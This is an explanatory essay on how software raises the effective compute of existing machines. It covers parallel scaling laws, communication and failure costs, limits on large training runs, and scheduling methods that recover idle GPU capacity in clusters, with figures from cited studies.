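# How software can gain effective compute from networked machines that already exist

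## What effective compute is and how software can raise it

Effective compute is the computing work that serves a task, multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Buying more or faster chips can raise it, and so can software that runs across a network. Many computers sit idle for part of the day, run well below their rated speed when they do work, and lose more time waiting for one another when they share a job. Software can recover some of these losses and also bring in machines that it did not have before.

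How large can such gains be, and can a network of existing machines yield them year after year or only once?

### Work, speed and the movement of data

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip performs per second. A teraFLOP is a trillion operations, and a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion. The H100, an AI chip Nvidia released in 2022, peaks at 1,979 teraFLOP/s, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification sheet from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

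That figure holds only for 8-bit numbers, which carry little detail. With 16-bit numbers, the same chip peaks at 989 teraFLOP/s. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. A peak speed therefore means little unless the precision is also given.

Most of the relevant computation comes from neural networks, AI models made of billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights using data. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the chips run a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. Inference, or running the finished model to get output, needs only the forward pass.

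Training a large language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a common approximation given in the European Commission's guidelines on which AI models fall under its AI Act (2025). A model with 3.8 billion parameters that trains on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A single H100 running at its 16-bit peak would take 2.4 years to do this, which is why developers divide training among many chips. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

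A chip needs data delivered to it before it can do arithmetic, so memory and bandwidth matter too. Memory holds the weights while the chip works, and bandwidth is the amount of data that a connection carries per second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read the whole memory in 24 milliseconds. It exchanges data with the other chips in its server at 450 gigabytes per second, so it can send the contents of its memory to one of them in about a fifth of a second. Over an internet line of one gigabit per second, the same transfer takes almost eleven minutes.

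Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, however short the message is. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to cross 6,000 kilometres of optical fibre, and more bandwidth does not reduce that time. An H100 could perform 59 trillion operations in the 30 milliseconds it spends waiting.

### The H100-equivalent

Adding up AI chips of different makes requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's theoretical peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as 0.66.

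The conversion is rough because it ignores everything about a chip except its peak arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, but IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes it as essentially an H100 with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, over 1.4 times the H100's. An H200 is therefore worth more than an H100 on jobs limited by memory.

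Differences in numerical precision also make the unit less accurate. The GB200 can work with 4-bit numbers, for which the H100 has no dedicated circuits. At that precision the GB200 reaches 10 petaFLOP/s, which is about five times the H100's best speed and twice what its rating of 2.53 H100-equivalents suggests.

Epoch AI calls the conversion approximate and considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. For inference, the error has become large. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6 times. The unit also leaves out the links between chips, so a thousand H100-equivalents in one building count the same as a thousand in scattered homes, even though training a model on them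 would be very different.

### The identity

Seven factors multiply to give effective compute:

**effective compute = N × P × a × u × e × T × A**

| Symbol | Meaning | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of machines | Gathering existing machines; manufacturing more |
| P | Peak speed per machine, in FLOP/s | A better chip |
| a | Availability: share of time in which a machine is free for the task | Filling idle time |
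| u | Utilisation: share of peak speed that a running job turns into useful work | Better scheduling of the work |
| e | Parallel efficiency: the speed-up from dividing a job among n machines, divided by n | Better division of the work |
| T | Time | Waiting longer |
| A | Algorithmic efficiency | A better algorithm |

The first six factors give a number of operations. A measures the efficiency of the algorithm in use relative to a reference algorithm, for which A is 1. If a new training method reaches the same result as the reference algorithm with half the operations, A is 2 and each operation counts as two.

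The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute as the number of chips times the duration times the peak speed times the average utilisation, or N × T × P × u. One of its examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula leaves out availability, which a developer can ignore when a cluster is reserved for one job. On a network of shared or borrowed machines, the time when machines are unavailable may be the largest loss of compute.

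A utilisation figure for a whole cluster usually includes the time that chips spend waiting for each other, which the longer identity counts under e. Multiplying such a figure by a parallel efficiency as well counts the same loss twice. Here u describes what a machine achieves on its own share of the job, and e accounts for the losses from dividing the job among machines.

Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, built a longer product of the same kind from measurements of SETI@home, a project that searched radio-telescope data for signs of alien life on volunteers' computers. In February 2006 it had about 332,000 active machines with a combined speed of 535 teraFLOP/s. The project's software was running 81% of the time, and for 84% of that time the owners' settings allowed it to compute. Other programs and other volunteer projects took a further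 share, which left 56%. Then came the cost of distrust: in their estimate two volunteers' machines perform every task, so that the project can compare the answers, and this halves what remains. The product was 0.28 of the hardware's speed, or 149.8 teraFLOP/s. (The paper's conclusion gives a sustained rate of only 95.5 teraFLOP/s and does not reconcile the two numbers, so the formula is best read as an estimate of potential.)

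Anderson and Fedak multiply averages, and they note that this assumes the factors are statistically independent, which they often are not. For example, a machine with a speed of 1 that is free 80% of the time and a machine with a speed of 3 that is free 20% of the time together deliver 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Multiplying the averages (two machines, mean speed 2, mean availability 50%) gives 2.0. If owners keep their best machines busiest, which seems likely, a calculation from averages will overstate what the network delivers.

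### Which factors software can move

Software on a network can raise N by gathering machines, raise a by filling idle time, raise u by scheduling work better, and raise e by dividing work better. A better chip raises P, but none of these four changes requires a new chip.

N also grows when factories make more chips, which is neither a software gain nor a better chip. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers up to late 2025, and attributes the growth in capacity both to rising production and to more powerful chips. A rise in the world's total compute is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a software gain. A is a software factor, but a better algorithm helps a single machine as much as a network, so its effect also has to be counted separately.

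A gain from lower precision could be counted under either P or u. Moving a job from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on an H100, for example, can double its speed on the same chip. It is cleaner to fix P at one precision and count the gain as a rise in u. If P is the chip's 8-bit speed, a 16-bit job can never exceed a utilisation of one half.

Utilisation is the least intuitive of the factors, because a chip can be in constant use and do very little arithmetic. Suppose an H100 runs a model of 70 billion parameters at 8 bits per weight for one user. The chip has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so utilisation is about 0.3%.

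The solution is to serve many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, total output rose until about 870 users shared the rack.

The model also includes a second technique, in which the software starts reading the next batch of prompts while it writes the current answers. This helps because arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip reads prompts, while memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes answers. By Epoch AI's formulas, the overlap cuts the time for a batch of 870 users from 2.2 seconds to about 1.3, a theoretical gain of two thirds from scheduling alone. When Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 real runs of a sister model, Kimi K2.5, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic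 speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 machines are each free 40% of the time, run at 30% of their peak when they work, and divide the job with a parallel efficiency of 0.8. With the algorithm held fixed, they deliver

100 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 9.6,

the work of 9.6 machines at full peak. If the machines are H100s and the job is the training of the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, it takes 91 days. A hundred chips that ran without any loss would need nine.

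Of the three fractions, utilisation has the most room to improve. Raising it to 1 would multiply the output by 3.3, compared with 2.5 for availability and 1.25 for parallel efficiency. Raising all three to 1 would multiply the output by a little over 10, which is the most any software could gain from these 100 machines with the same algorithm.

Real networks will stop well short of that limit. If utilisation rose to 65%, the figure Epoch AI fitted for one family of models on well-run servers, and availability rose to 68%, the share of time SETI@home's machines were on and allowed to compute, output would rise 3.7 times. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the two percentages come from very different systems, but a gain of a few times is a more sensible expectation than a tenfold one.

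N differs in that its limit depends on how many machines exist outside the fleet. A program that starts on 100 machines has enormous room to grow, but a company that already has a large part of the world's chips has much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and that Nvidia had sold over 13 million by then. Nvidia's chips made up about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, which puts the total near 20 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had gained every AI chip on earth, its raw capacity would have grown about elevenfold.

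Adding machines also tends to lower the other factors. If a second hundred machines join the example network over slow connections, and this cuts parallel efficiency from 0.8 to 0.5, output rises from 9.6 to 12 instead of doubling to 19.2. If parallel efficiency falls to 0.4, the new machines add nothing.

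## How much faster a job runs when it is divided among machines

The speed-up from dividing a job among n machines is the time the job takes on one machine divided by the time it takes on n. A hundred machines rarely give a speed-up of 100, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones, the machines spend time exchanging data, and fast machines wait for slow ones.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law

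Suppose a job takes one hour on one machine, and a share s of that hour goes to serial work, meaning steps that have to follow one another. The rest splits evenly among n machines. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/n hours, so the speed-up is

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

By Amdahl's law, a job with 5% serial work runs S = 1/(0.05 + 0.0095) = 16.8 times as fast on 100 machines as on one, so parallel efficiency (e in the identity) is 17%. A thousand machines give a speedup of 19.6, and no number of machines gives more than 1/0.05 = 20.

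The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument without an equation. Amdahl (1967) estimated that 40% of the instructions computers executed were for organising data, which seemed to be sequential work. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, which would limit the speed-up to between five and seven times.

Two decades later, three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. Their serial share was 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of about 200 at best. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) explained that the size of the simulations had increased with the number of processors. People who get a larger machine usually run a larger problem, so he held the running time constant rather than the job size.

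Suppose, then, that a job takes one hour on n machines, and a share s of that hour is serial. A single machine would need s hours for the serial part and (1 − s)n hours for the rest. The speed-up is

S = s + (1 − s)n,

which for 5% and 100 machines is 0.05 + 95, or about 95.

The Sandia result did not disprove Amdahl's law, although *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a NASA report, notes that some newspapers concluded it had. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measures the serial part as a share of the running time on many processors, whereas Amdahl measures it as a share of the time on one. In the example above, one machine would take 95.05 hours, and the serial part would still take 0.05 hours, or 0.053% of the total. With that figure for s, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 95.

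Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job that someone wants done sooner, such as generating a single answer from a language model, while Gustafson's law applies to work that grows with the number of machines, such as serving more users or running more experiments.

Training can follow either law. In data parallelism, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch, the set of tokens used for one update of the weights. The machines then combine their gradients, the calculated changes to the weights. If the batch stays the same size, adding machines leaves each with less work but increases communication. *Tula* (2026) reports that eight machines got through the training data faster than a larger group using the same batch size. When the batch grew with the number of machines, training needed fewer steps and adding machines helped.

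However, further increases in batch size eventually add less and less progress per step. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a formula from McCandlish and colleagues in which progress per step is proportional to 1/(1 + b_crit/b), where b is the batch size and b_crit is the critical batch size, at which a step makes half the progress it would with an infinitely large batch. Going from b_crit to four times b_crit raises progress per step from 50% to 80% of that maximum, so four times as much computing per step yields only 1.6 times the progress, even if the machines are fully busy.

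### The cost of communication

Neither law includes the time machines spend talking to one another. A simple way to add it is

T(n) = W/n + cn,

where W is the work in machine-seconds and c is the communication time that each machine adds. The formula fits a job in which one coordinator deals with the machines in turn. With W = 10,000 seconds and c = 1 second:

| Machines | Work (s) | Communication (s) | Total (s) | Speed-up |
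|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 250 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 9.9 |

The total is lowest where its slope, −W/n² + c, equals zero, which gives n = √(W/c) = 100. Adding more machines than that slows the job down. Using all 100 would be wasteful, since the first 50 provide four fifths of the best speed-up. For a job four times as large, the best number of machines would only double.

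Better software can change this curve. In an all-reduce, the standard way to combine gradients, machines pass partial sums among themselves instead of sending them to a coordinator. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that each chip then has to receive only about two numbers per gradient value, however many chips take part. In one common version, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. If c log₂ n replaces cn in the example, the best number of machines rises from 100 to about 6,900 and the speed-up from 50 to about 700.

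*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of the Apertus models on a Swiss supercomputer. Every exchange between chips carried a fixed delay, so many small exchanges seriously slowed the training. The engineers merged them into fewer, larger ones. After this and other fixes, training of a 70-billion-parameter model reached around 80% parallel efficiency on 4,096 chips.

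The speedup also depends on the cluster's physical layout. *X-MoE* (2025) measured one type of exchange on the American supercomputer Frontier and found that its duration was stable between 32 and 256 chips but rose sharply beyond that. A rack there holds up to 256 chips, and traffic between racks probably competes with other people's jobs. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports more generally that training jobs often speed up well on a few servers and then plateau, and that the network is often the cause.

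### Slow machines and failures

In synchronous training, a step ends only when the last machine has finished. If each of 100 machines has a 1% chance of being slow in a step, the chance that all finish on time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For 1,000 machines, it is 0.004%. If a slow machine takes twice as long as usual, each machine is only 1% slower on average, but the average step on 100 machines takes 63% longer.

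Engineers call these slow machines stragglers. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,079 training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 chips. The researchers used records of how long each operation took to simulate how fast each job would have run if no machine had lagged. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all chip-hours.

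The ByteDance jobs did not behave like the 1% example, though. The delays were much the same from step to step, and broken or badly configured machines explained most of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the slow jobs. A more common cause was uneven division of the work. Sometimes the chips with the model's last layers had an extra calculation to do, and sometimes one machine received a long text while others received short ones. Much of the 10.4% therefore looks recoverable by software. (ByteDance gave each job identical chips and a generous network, so a collection of home computers would probably have more trouble with the machines themselves.)

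One remedy is to run a copy of each of the 100 tasks on a second machine. Both machines are then slow only 0.01% of the time, so 99% of steps finish on schedule. If slow machines take twice as long, the job runs 1.6 times faster, which is too little to justify using twice as many machines. If they take ten times as long, the job runs six times faster, and the copies are well worth running. Copies don't help when the work is divided unevenly, because the second machine gets the same oversized task.

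Asynchronous work avoids the waiting because each machine sends in its gradient when it is ready and carries on. But other machines may have changed the weights in the meantime, in which case the gradient was calculated from outdated weights. Lin and colleagues report that developers of large language models rarely use this method because they worry about accuracy.

A machine that fails outright can stop the whole job. The time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips (*SPARe*, 2026). A typical chip runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years, before it fails (*FFTrainer*, 2025), but a cluster of tens of thousands has a failure every few hours. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, the job was interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). Automated recovery still kept over 90%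 of the training time productive.

The usual protection is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state from which the job can restart. Saving often wastes time, and saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. *SPARe* gives the best interval as

T_c = T_s + √(T_s² + 2T_s(T_f + T_r)),

where T_s is the time to save, T_f the time between failures and T_r the time to restart. If saving takes one minute, restarting takes ten and a failure comes every three hours, the job should save about every 20 minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every half hour and should save every ten.

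By then, stopping everything for each failure wastes a lot of time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, reports that ordinary synchronous training at this scale was productive only 44% of the time. (GPUs are chips like the H100.) Their software restarts only the group of chips that contains the failure, while other groups, each with its own copy of the model, continue. This raised productive time to 80%, so the same chips did 1.8 times as much work, and the researchers found no meaningful loss of accuracy. *FailBench* (2026) says that no published study had compared such methods across different ways of dividing training on the same cluster, so it is less clear how this one compares with its rivals.

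### Which workloads divide well

Independent trials, such as testing a thousand settings of a program or running a model on a thousand unrelated questions, divide best. Computer scientists call such work embarrassingly parallel, and TU Delft's course slides define it as computations that can run simultaneously without interacting. The main loss comes at the end, when some machines have nothing left to do. If 100 machines run 150 one-hour trials, the job takes two hours and parallel efficiency is 75%. With 10,050 trials, efficiency is 99.5%.

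In a loosely coupled search, machines explore different possibilities and occasionally share what they have found. If they work for ten minutes and then spend six seconds exchanging results, communication takes about 1% of the time. Duplicated effort may waste more time, because a machine can spend those ten minutes on an idea that another has already ruled out. Teams of AI agents working on a shared project face the same problem.

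Tightly coupled training is harder to divide because its machines exchange data at every step, and some exchange it at every layer of the model. It works well in a cluster with fast links, but over ordinary internet connections it requires methods that communicate much less.

Dividing strictly serial reasoning among machines barely speeds it up. A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Several chips can share the work on each token, but they have to exchange results as it passes through the layers. In a model with 120 layers, two exchanges per layer and a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange (the figures Epoch AI uses for training), the exchanges alone take 2.2 milliseconds per token. A chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long therefore takes at least 22 seconds, however many chips share the work. Extra machines can work on other questions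 in that time.

### The limit on very large training runs

Even inside a well-built cluster, moving data limits how far training can be spread. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month run could be before data movement seriously reduced utilisation. An experiment would have required millions of chips, so they built a simulation that searches for the best way to divide the job. It can combine data parallelism with three other methods: splitting a layer's weights, placing successive layers on different chips, and, in sparse models, distributing the specialised parts called experts.

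A larger run with the same deadline needs more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every calculation. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but moves only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter, so below a certain size the chip spends longer moving numbers than calculating.

For H100s and a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, simulated utilisation fell below 80% of a single chip's at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Such a run would need 2.6 million H100s even if they all ran at their 16-bit peak. For sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the threshold was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With dense models, the threshold was higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100 improved on the A100 more in arithmetic speed than in its ability to move data. A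 better chip can therefore raise P in the identity while lowering e.

Beyond the threshold, adding chips still speeds up training, but by less than before. In the cases Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider typical, doubling the number of chips makes training about 1.6 times faster.

Latency sets a harder limit. With Epoch AI's figures of 120 layers and 9 microseconds, a training step needs at least 4.3 milliseconds for its forward and backward passes. Three months allow 1.8 billion such steps, which process 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens at four million tokens per step. That is enough to train a model of about 360 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, a standard rule for making the best use of training compute. The training would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and adding chips could not fit a larger run of this kind into three months.

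By the same calculation, if every exchange took 30 milliseconds, the time a signal needs to cross 6,000 kilometres of fibre, the largest possible run would be about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over ten million times smaller. Distant machines can take part in larger runs only if they exchange data far less often.

The estimate of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP depends heavily on how fast batch sizes can grow, because the efficient amount of training compute rises with the square of the batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a cautious growth rate. Epoch AI found that the drop in utilisation moves to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP with a faster rate, measured by Zhang and colleagues in 2024. The drop moves to 3 × 10³³ FLOP with a still faster rate from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic.

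Later research gives some support to the middle figure. *Power Lines* (2025) cites measurements in which the critical batch size grows as the 0.47 power of the amount of training data and hardly changes with model size. Doubling the critical batch size would then take about 4.4 times as much data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also attributes most of the growth to data.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) adds that the critical batch size changes during training. It starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off, and the pattern is similar in models of one and seven billion parameters. When batches started small and grew during training, the smaller model reached a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. The true limit may well be higher than the first estimate, but experiments at this scale cannot show by how much, because a dense run at the 2 × 10²⁸ limit would train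 about 15 trillion parameters, two thousand times as many as the larger of these models.

Better connections would also help. In the simulation, cutting all delays tenfold raised the limit for dense models on H100s to 10²⁹ FLOP, and linking all chips as fast as those within a server raised it to 4 × 10²⁹. Doing both raised it to 5 × 10³¹. The paper's conclusion nevertheless allows for at most a hundredfold gain from better connections, perhaps because the combined case was considered unrealistic. Nvidia has since increased the number of chips joined by fast links from the eight per server assumed in the paper to 72 in a GB200 rack.

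*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) repeats both original limits unchanged. Epoch AI expected training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP about three years after the 2024 analysis. By its own numbers, a largest known run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of four to five times a year, it would take closer to four.

Failures could become a problem before then. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph left them out of their analysis and thought they would probably be manageable even with a million chips. But even with Meta's improved software, a cluster of about 100,000 chips lost 20% of its time to failures, and a cluster ten times larger would fail about ten times as often.

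## Recovering idle capacity in a fleet under one owner

A company or university that owns many chips can raise its effective compute by keeping them busier. Because it controls the machines and the links between them, it doesn't need to check strangers' results or wait for other owners to stop using their machines. It loses compute through low availability (a in the identity) and low utilisation (u). Most published measurements come from universities and rarely used online services, where both tend to be low.

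### Four kinds of idleness

Some chips sit idle because no job has been assigned to them, even while people are waiting for chips. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded a week of activity on a university cluster of 219 GPUs and found that average compute use was 19.8%. The university had split the cluster among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. Groups submitted jobs in bursts during the day and hit their limits while capacity reserved for other groups went unused. Short jobs typically waited 47 minutes to start, longer than they took to run.

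Other chips are assigned to a job that isn't using them. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, monitored 756 GPUs on an academic cluster for 31 days. In jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs had no program loaded for 24% of the time, for example because the job was still downloading a model. They spent another 15% of the time with a program loaded but doing almost nothing, in stretches of five seconds or more, often just after data had moved between the GPU and the rest of the computer. The GPUs were active for the remaining 61%, although activity of only 5% was enough to count as active.

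In the worst case, a job holds its chips idle like this and never starts computing. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million records of jobs that Alibaba had placed on its machines. In 52.7% of the records, the job never became ready to compute, almost always on a machine with enough GPUs for it. This is a share of records, not GPU time, so it does not mean that Alibaba lost half its capacity this way.

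A GPU that is running a job may also have idle capacity, because it contains many small processors (an A100 has 108) and the job can leave most of them unused. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) measured activity ten times a second on 319 A100s at a university, covering 7,399 jobs over ten days in autumn 2024. Half of the jobs that ran on a single GPU used less than 5% of its processing capacity on average. Average use across the whole cluster was higher, at 29%, probably because many of the low-use jobs were short. The median wait was still almost two hours for one GPU and two days for several.

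The last kind of idleness is unused memory. The same cluster used 16% of its GPU memory. *Harvest* (Gopal and Kaffes, 2026) collects figures from other fleets, which vary widely. On 68% of the machines in an Alibaba dataset from 2020, jobs took up at most a fifth of the GPU memory. On Kalos, a cluster for developing language models, half of the GPUs used more than three quarters of theirs. Spare memory can hold a second job or a larger batch, which helps because memory often limits how fast a chip generates text.

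A figure for "GPU utilisation" can hide idle capacity. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which any program is running on the chip, so a job that uses one of an A100's 108 processors can register as 100%. Sheinberg and colleagues used a finer measure, the share of processors that are active. This still differs from u, because a processor counts as active even while it waits for data.

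Suppose jobs hold 90% of a cluster's chips, those chips are active 60% of the time, and an active chip uses 30% of its processors. The cluster's utilisation is then 90%, 54% or 16%, depending on the definition. An owner who knows only the 16% figure cannot tell whether to change the quotas, load programs faster or put two jobs on each chip.

### Fitting more jobs onto a cluster

Backfilling runs smaller jobs on machines that would otherwise sit idle while a large job waits. In a cluster of eight GPUs, for example, one job might occupy five for two more hours while the next job in line needs all eight. If the cluster runs jobs strictly in order, three GPUs sit idle for two hours. With backfilling, the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) uses them to run jobs from further down the queue that need at most three GPUs and will finish within two hours. This recovers up to six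 GPU-hours without delaying the large job.

The scheduler needs to know how long jobs will take, and users are bad at predicting this. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about 20% of requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual time. The scheduler will not place a one-hour job in a two-hour gap if its owner asked for eight hours. Past behaviour may be a better guide, because 78% of users at the university that Wang and colleagues studied repeatedly submitted jobs of similar kind and length.

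Admitting jobs in a better order can also reduce the number that hold chips without starting. Zhang and Liao trained a model to predict which jobs would become ready and admitted those first. In a replay of the Alibaba records, the share of GPUs held by jobs that never became ready fell from 43.6% to 27.2%. The replay assumes that a job that failed to start in the records would also have failed at another time or in another order, so the real gain could differ.

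Preemption lets a low-priority job use idle chips assigned to another group until that group needs them back. The job then saves a checkpoint, stops, and later resumes from it on other chips. This lets a group exceed its quota at night without making others wait long in the morning. The job loses the time spent saving and reloading, plus any work done since its last checkpoint if it has to stop immediately.

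Two jobs can also share one chip. The best pairs have different needs, such as one job that computes a lot with little memory and one that does the opposite. Wang and colleagues found that 41% of the pairs running at the same time on their cluster were complementary in this way. If two such jobs share a chip and each runs at 90% of the speed it had alone, the chip does 1.8 times as much work. But if their combined memory use exceeds what the chip has, one of them can crash. On the cluster with 319 A100s, only 5% of the single-GPU jobs ever used three quarters of the memory, so there was usually room for a second job.

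*DeepShare* combines quota borrowing, preemption and chip sharing in one scheduler. It reached an average utilisation of 70.6% in a simulation that mostly replayed jobs from a different cluster, so comparing this figure with the measured 19.8% is misleading. The best rival method reached about 54.5% in the same simulation, so the new scheduler's utilisation was 1.3 times as high. In a real test on 16 GPUs, jobs finished 34% sooner on average.

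An owner can lend a chip's spare memory without lending its processors. Gopal and Kaffes stored parts of a model in the memory of a neighbouring H100 instead of the server's slower main memory, and the model generated text 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast. They forced half of each model's experts off the main GPU, even though some of the models would have fit on it. The gain therefore applies to models too large for the chips that run them.

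### Lending chips between requests

An online service has to respond whenever a user turns up, so it usually keeps its chips even when nobody is using it. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ModelLess*, using a week of requests to 223 services at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The services ran on 1,100 H20 GPUs, Nvidia's slower version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The researchers calculated how much GPU time would become free if a service released its chips after a certain time without requests and took five seconds to resume.

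| Time without requests before release | Share of GPU time released | Median gap | Released time in gaps of an hour or more | Returns per GPU per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 29 seconds | 54% | 194 |
| 60 seconds | 47.8% | 62 seconds | 59% | 99 |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 4.8 minutes | 74% | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 29 minutes | 90% | 2.8 |

With a 60-second threshold, half the gaps last about a minute or less, but most of the idle time is in gaps of at least an hour. A borrower would therefore get long stretches of work, but the returning owner would interrupt it about 99 times a day.

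The borrower's loading time hardly matters, because the gaps it makes unusable are short anyway. When Shi and colleagues raised it from 2 to 30 seconds, the capacity available for lending fell only from 512 to 474 GPUs. How quickly the owner's service can return matters much more. If it takes four minutes, as it does when a model has to be loaded from disk, too many requests time out in 69% to 85% of the services, and only 8% of GPU time can be lent.

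Keeping a sleeping model's weights in the server's main memory lets a large model wake in about four seconds instead of more than four minutes. At this speed, and with a fairly loose limit on waiting times, 38% of GPU time could be lent, equivalent to 417 of the 1,100 GPUs. Setting a separate threshold for each service would raise this to 46%. Both figures are upper bounds because they assume that there is always enough work to fill the gaps and that all of a service's machines are idle at the same time.

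On a single server with eight GPUs, interrupting the borrower by pausing its unfinished requests and resuming them later produced 22% more tokens than cancelling them and starting again. Lending also slowed service for the owner's users. The slowest 1% of their requests waited 10 to 11 seconds for the first token of an answer.

About 3,000 more GPUs belonged to services that received no valid requests. Ant Group kept these services ready for later tests or for returning to an older version. Automatic checks regularly activated them, so their GPUs were never released. There are nearly three times as many of these GPUs as in the fleet in the table, but nobody has measured how much of their capacity could be recovered.

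### Pooling many models on fewer chips

Alibaba's cloud platform offered 779 models, and the least popular 94% of them received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets these models share GPUs.

The simplest arrangement gives every model at least one GPU. Keeping several models in the memory of one GPU is better, but only two or three of typical size fit. A third option is to load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the answer is complete. Many more models can then share a chip, but answers take so long that a surprising number of models are in use at any moment. If each of M models receives λ requests per second at random, and an answer takes T seconds, the expected number in use is

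M × (1 − e^(−λT)).

If each of 100 models receives one request every 27 seconds and takes 16.8 seconds to answer it, 47 models are in use at once. They need 47 GPUs if each GPU can serve one model at a time, so pooling saves only about half the GPUs.

Aegaeon can switch models in the middle of an answer because a GPU generates tokens faster than users need them. While one user receives the tokens already generated at a steady pace, the GPU switches to another model and works on someone else's request. Switching has to be quick, but at first it could take tens of seconds. Aegaeon cut this to less than a second by reusing parts of the software that were already running and preparing memory in advance.

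In production, Aegaeon served 47 models on 213 H20 GPUs, where Alibaba had previously used 1,192. That is 82% fewer GPUs, or 5.6 times as many models per GPU. The researchers saw no missed response targets or interruptions during 70 hours of monitoring. In laboratory tests, Aegaeon served up to seven models for each of the ten GPUs that wrote the answers, or up to 4.4 per GPU when the six that read the prompts are included. With the strictest targets (two seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each further one), it lost its advantage over keeping two models in memory.

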